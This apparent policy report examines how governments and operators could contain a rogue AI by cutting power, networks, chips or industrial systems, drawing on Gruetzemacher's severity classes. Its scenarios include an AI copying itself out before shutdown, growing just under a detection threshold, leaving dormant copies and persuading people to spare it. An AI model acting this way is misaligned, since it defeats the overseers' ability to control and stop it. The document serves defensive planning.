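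Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the US power grid provide no quick way to disconnect an industrial site over what it is doing. Power companies do cut off customers when the grid is in danger, but a rogue AI could harm people thousands of miles away without endangering the grid. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the AI might have copied itself elsewhere.

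Even if Congress changed the law, data centres would still have backup power. When the grid fails, batteries take over at once and generators follow. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to their own supplies, which suddenly cut demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts. Grid operators had to act to bring the voltage back down. Disconnecting many data centres at once could therefore cause problems for everyone else on the grid.

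If a site had fuel for 48 hours, an agent with a one-gigabit connection could send out about 21 copies of a one-terabyte model before the generators stopped. Officials would therefore need to cut the network before or at the same time as the power. They could also block fuel deliveries or send people in to stop the generators, but anyone who can get in to do that can also switch off the servers, which is quicker. Grid disconnection is most useful against a site without much backup power, or one that nobody can safely enter.

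In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that need authorisation to run. Backup power would not defeat this switch, because an AI would lose its computing power when the chips' licence expired, even if the generators had fuel and the building was abroad. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need to be made much harder to circumvent. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to require the technology. Whoever issued the licences would hold a very powerful switch that could be misused or captured, like any central control.

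### Deciding in advance what to cut

The six steps don't specify how much disruption a government should accept. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) tries to match the response to the emergency, starting with whether people could regain control at all. If they could, but only with extreme sacrifices, the government needs a response plan. If they couldn't, only work done beforehand would help.

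He separates recoverable cases in which an AI deliberately undermines human control from accidents, such as many automated systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise. He proposes measures in three classes of severity for each kind.

| Class | Against an AI that resists control | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AIs sent against it | Automatic stops, confined environments, human approval at set points |
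| 1 | Splitting up or shutting down networks, denying it computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up the national network, emergency controls on computing |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries, separating infrastructure at borders |

An internet off-switch belongs in the middle class of measures, after trying to isolate particular systems and before cutting the power that people need to live. For a single building, Colgan and colleagues also put disconnecting the network before cutting the power.

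For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically at a preset threshold and are easy to reset. US stock exchanges have one that pauses trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. He thinks developers and governments could install similar devices for AI now, with little political difficulty. Choosing the threshold would be hard, because nobody has a measure like a share index that shows whether AI agents are out of control. A cloud company might start with a narrow rule, such as pausing any account whose computing use grows tenfold in an hour without a person's approval.

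An adversarial AI would adapt to a fixed threshold, perhaps by growing ninefold to stay below it. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends deliberate escalation, with officials authorising each measure and keeping it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices or persuade someone to spare it, so lifting the measures early could let it spread again.

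The distinction is useful for planning, but it may be hard to apply during an incident. Experts still disagree about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were defying their developer or doing what their training had rewarded, and the players in RAND's exercise struggled to identify an attacker at all. But the mildest measures in the two columns are compatible, so a company can pause a suspicious agent before working out why it acted as it did.

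Gruetzemacher particularly emphasises resilience, in two senses. The first is blocking the ways an AI could become impossible to stop, for example by fitting autonomous machines with hardware that cannot operate without cryptographic authorisation. The second is preparing people for the effects of the response, with reserves of food and medicine and spare sources of power. He argues that leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know people can survive it.

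Iran's domestic network had a similar effect, and the government used it to keep its people offline for almost three months. So resilience can make an off-switch easier to abuse as well as easier to use properly. The risk depends on which preparations a government makes. Stocks of medicine protect people whoever is in charge, while a national network with a central gateway mostly gives the government more control.

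He also suggests that strong preparations might deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making it less certain of success. This is speculative, since an AI that expected to be contained might equally hide for longer.

### Running essential services without the internet

A power company that can disconnect itself doesn't need to know where the AI is or rely on anyone's emergency powers. In May 2025 several US agencies, including the federal cybersecurity agency, advised organisations that use industrial control systems to take those systems off the public internet and to practise running the equipment by hand.

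Manual operation has worked in a real attack. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them, which might not be true of a newer, more automated network.

Disconnection also protects only the part of an organisation that can run alone. In 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol in several states. An exercise that tests only the pumps and valves would not show whether the company could take orders, pay its staff and bill its customers with the office network switched off.
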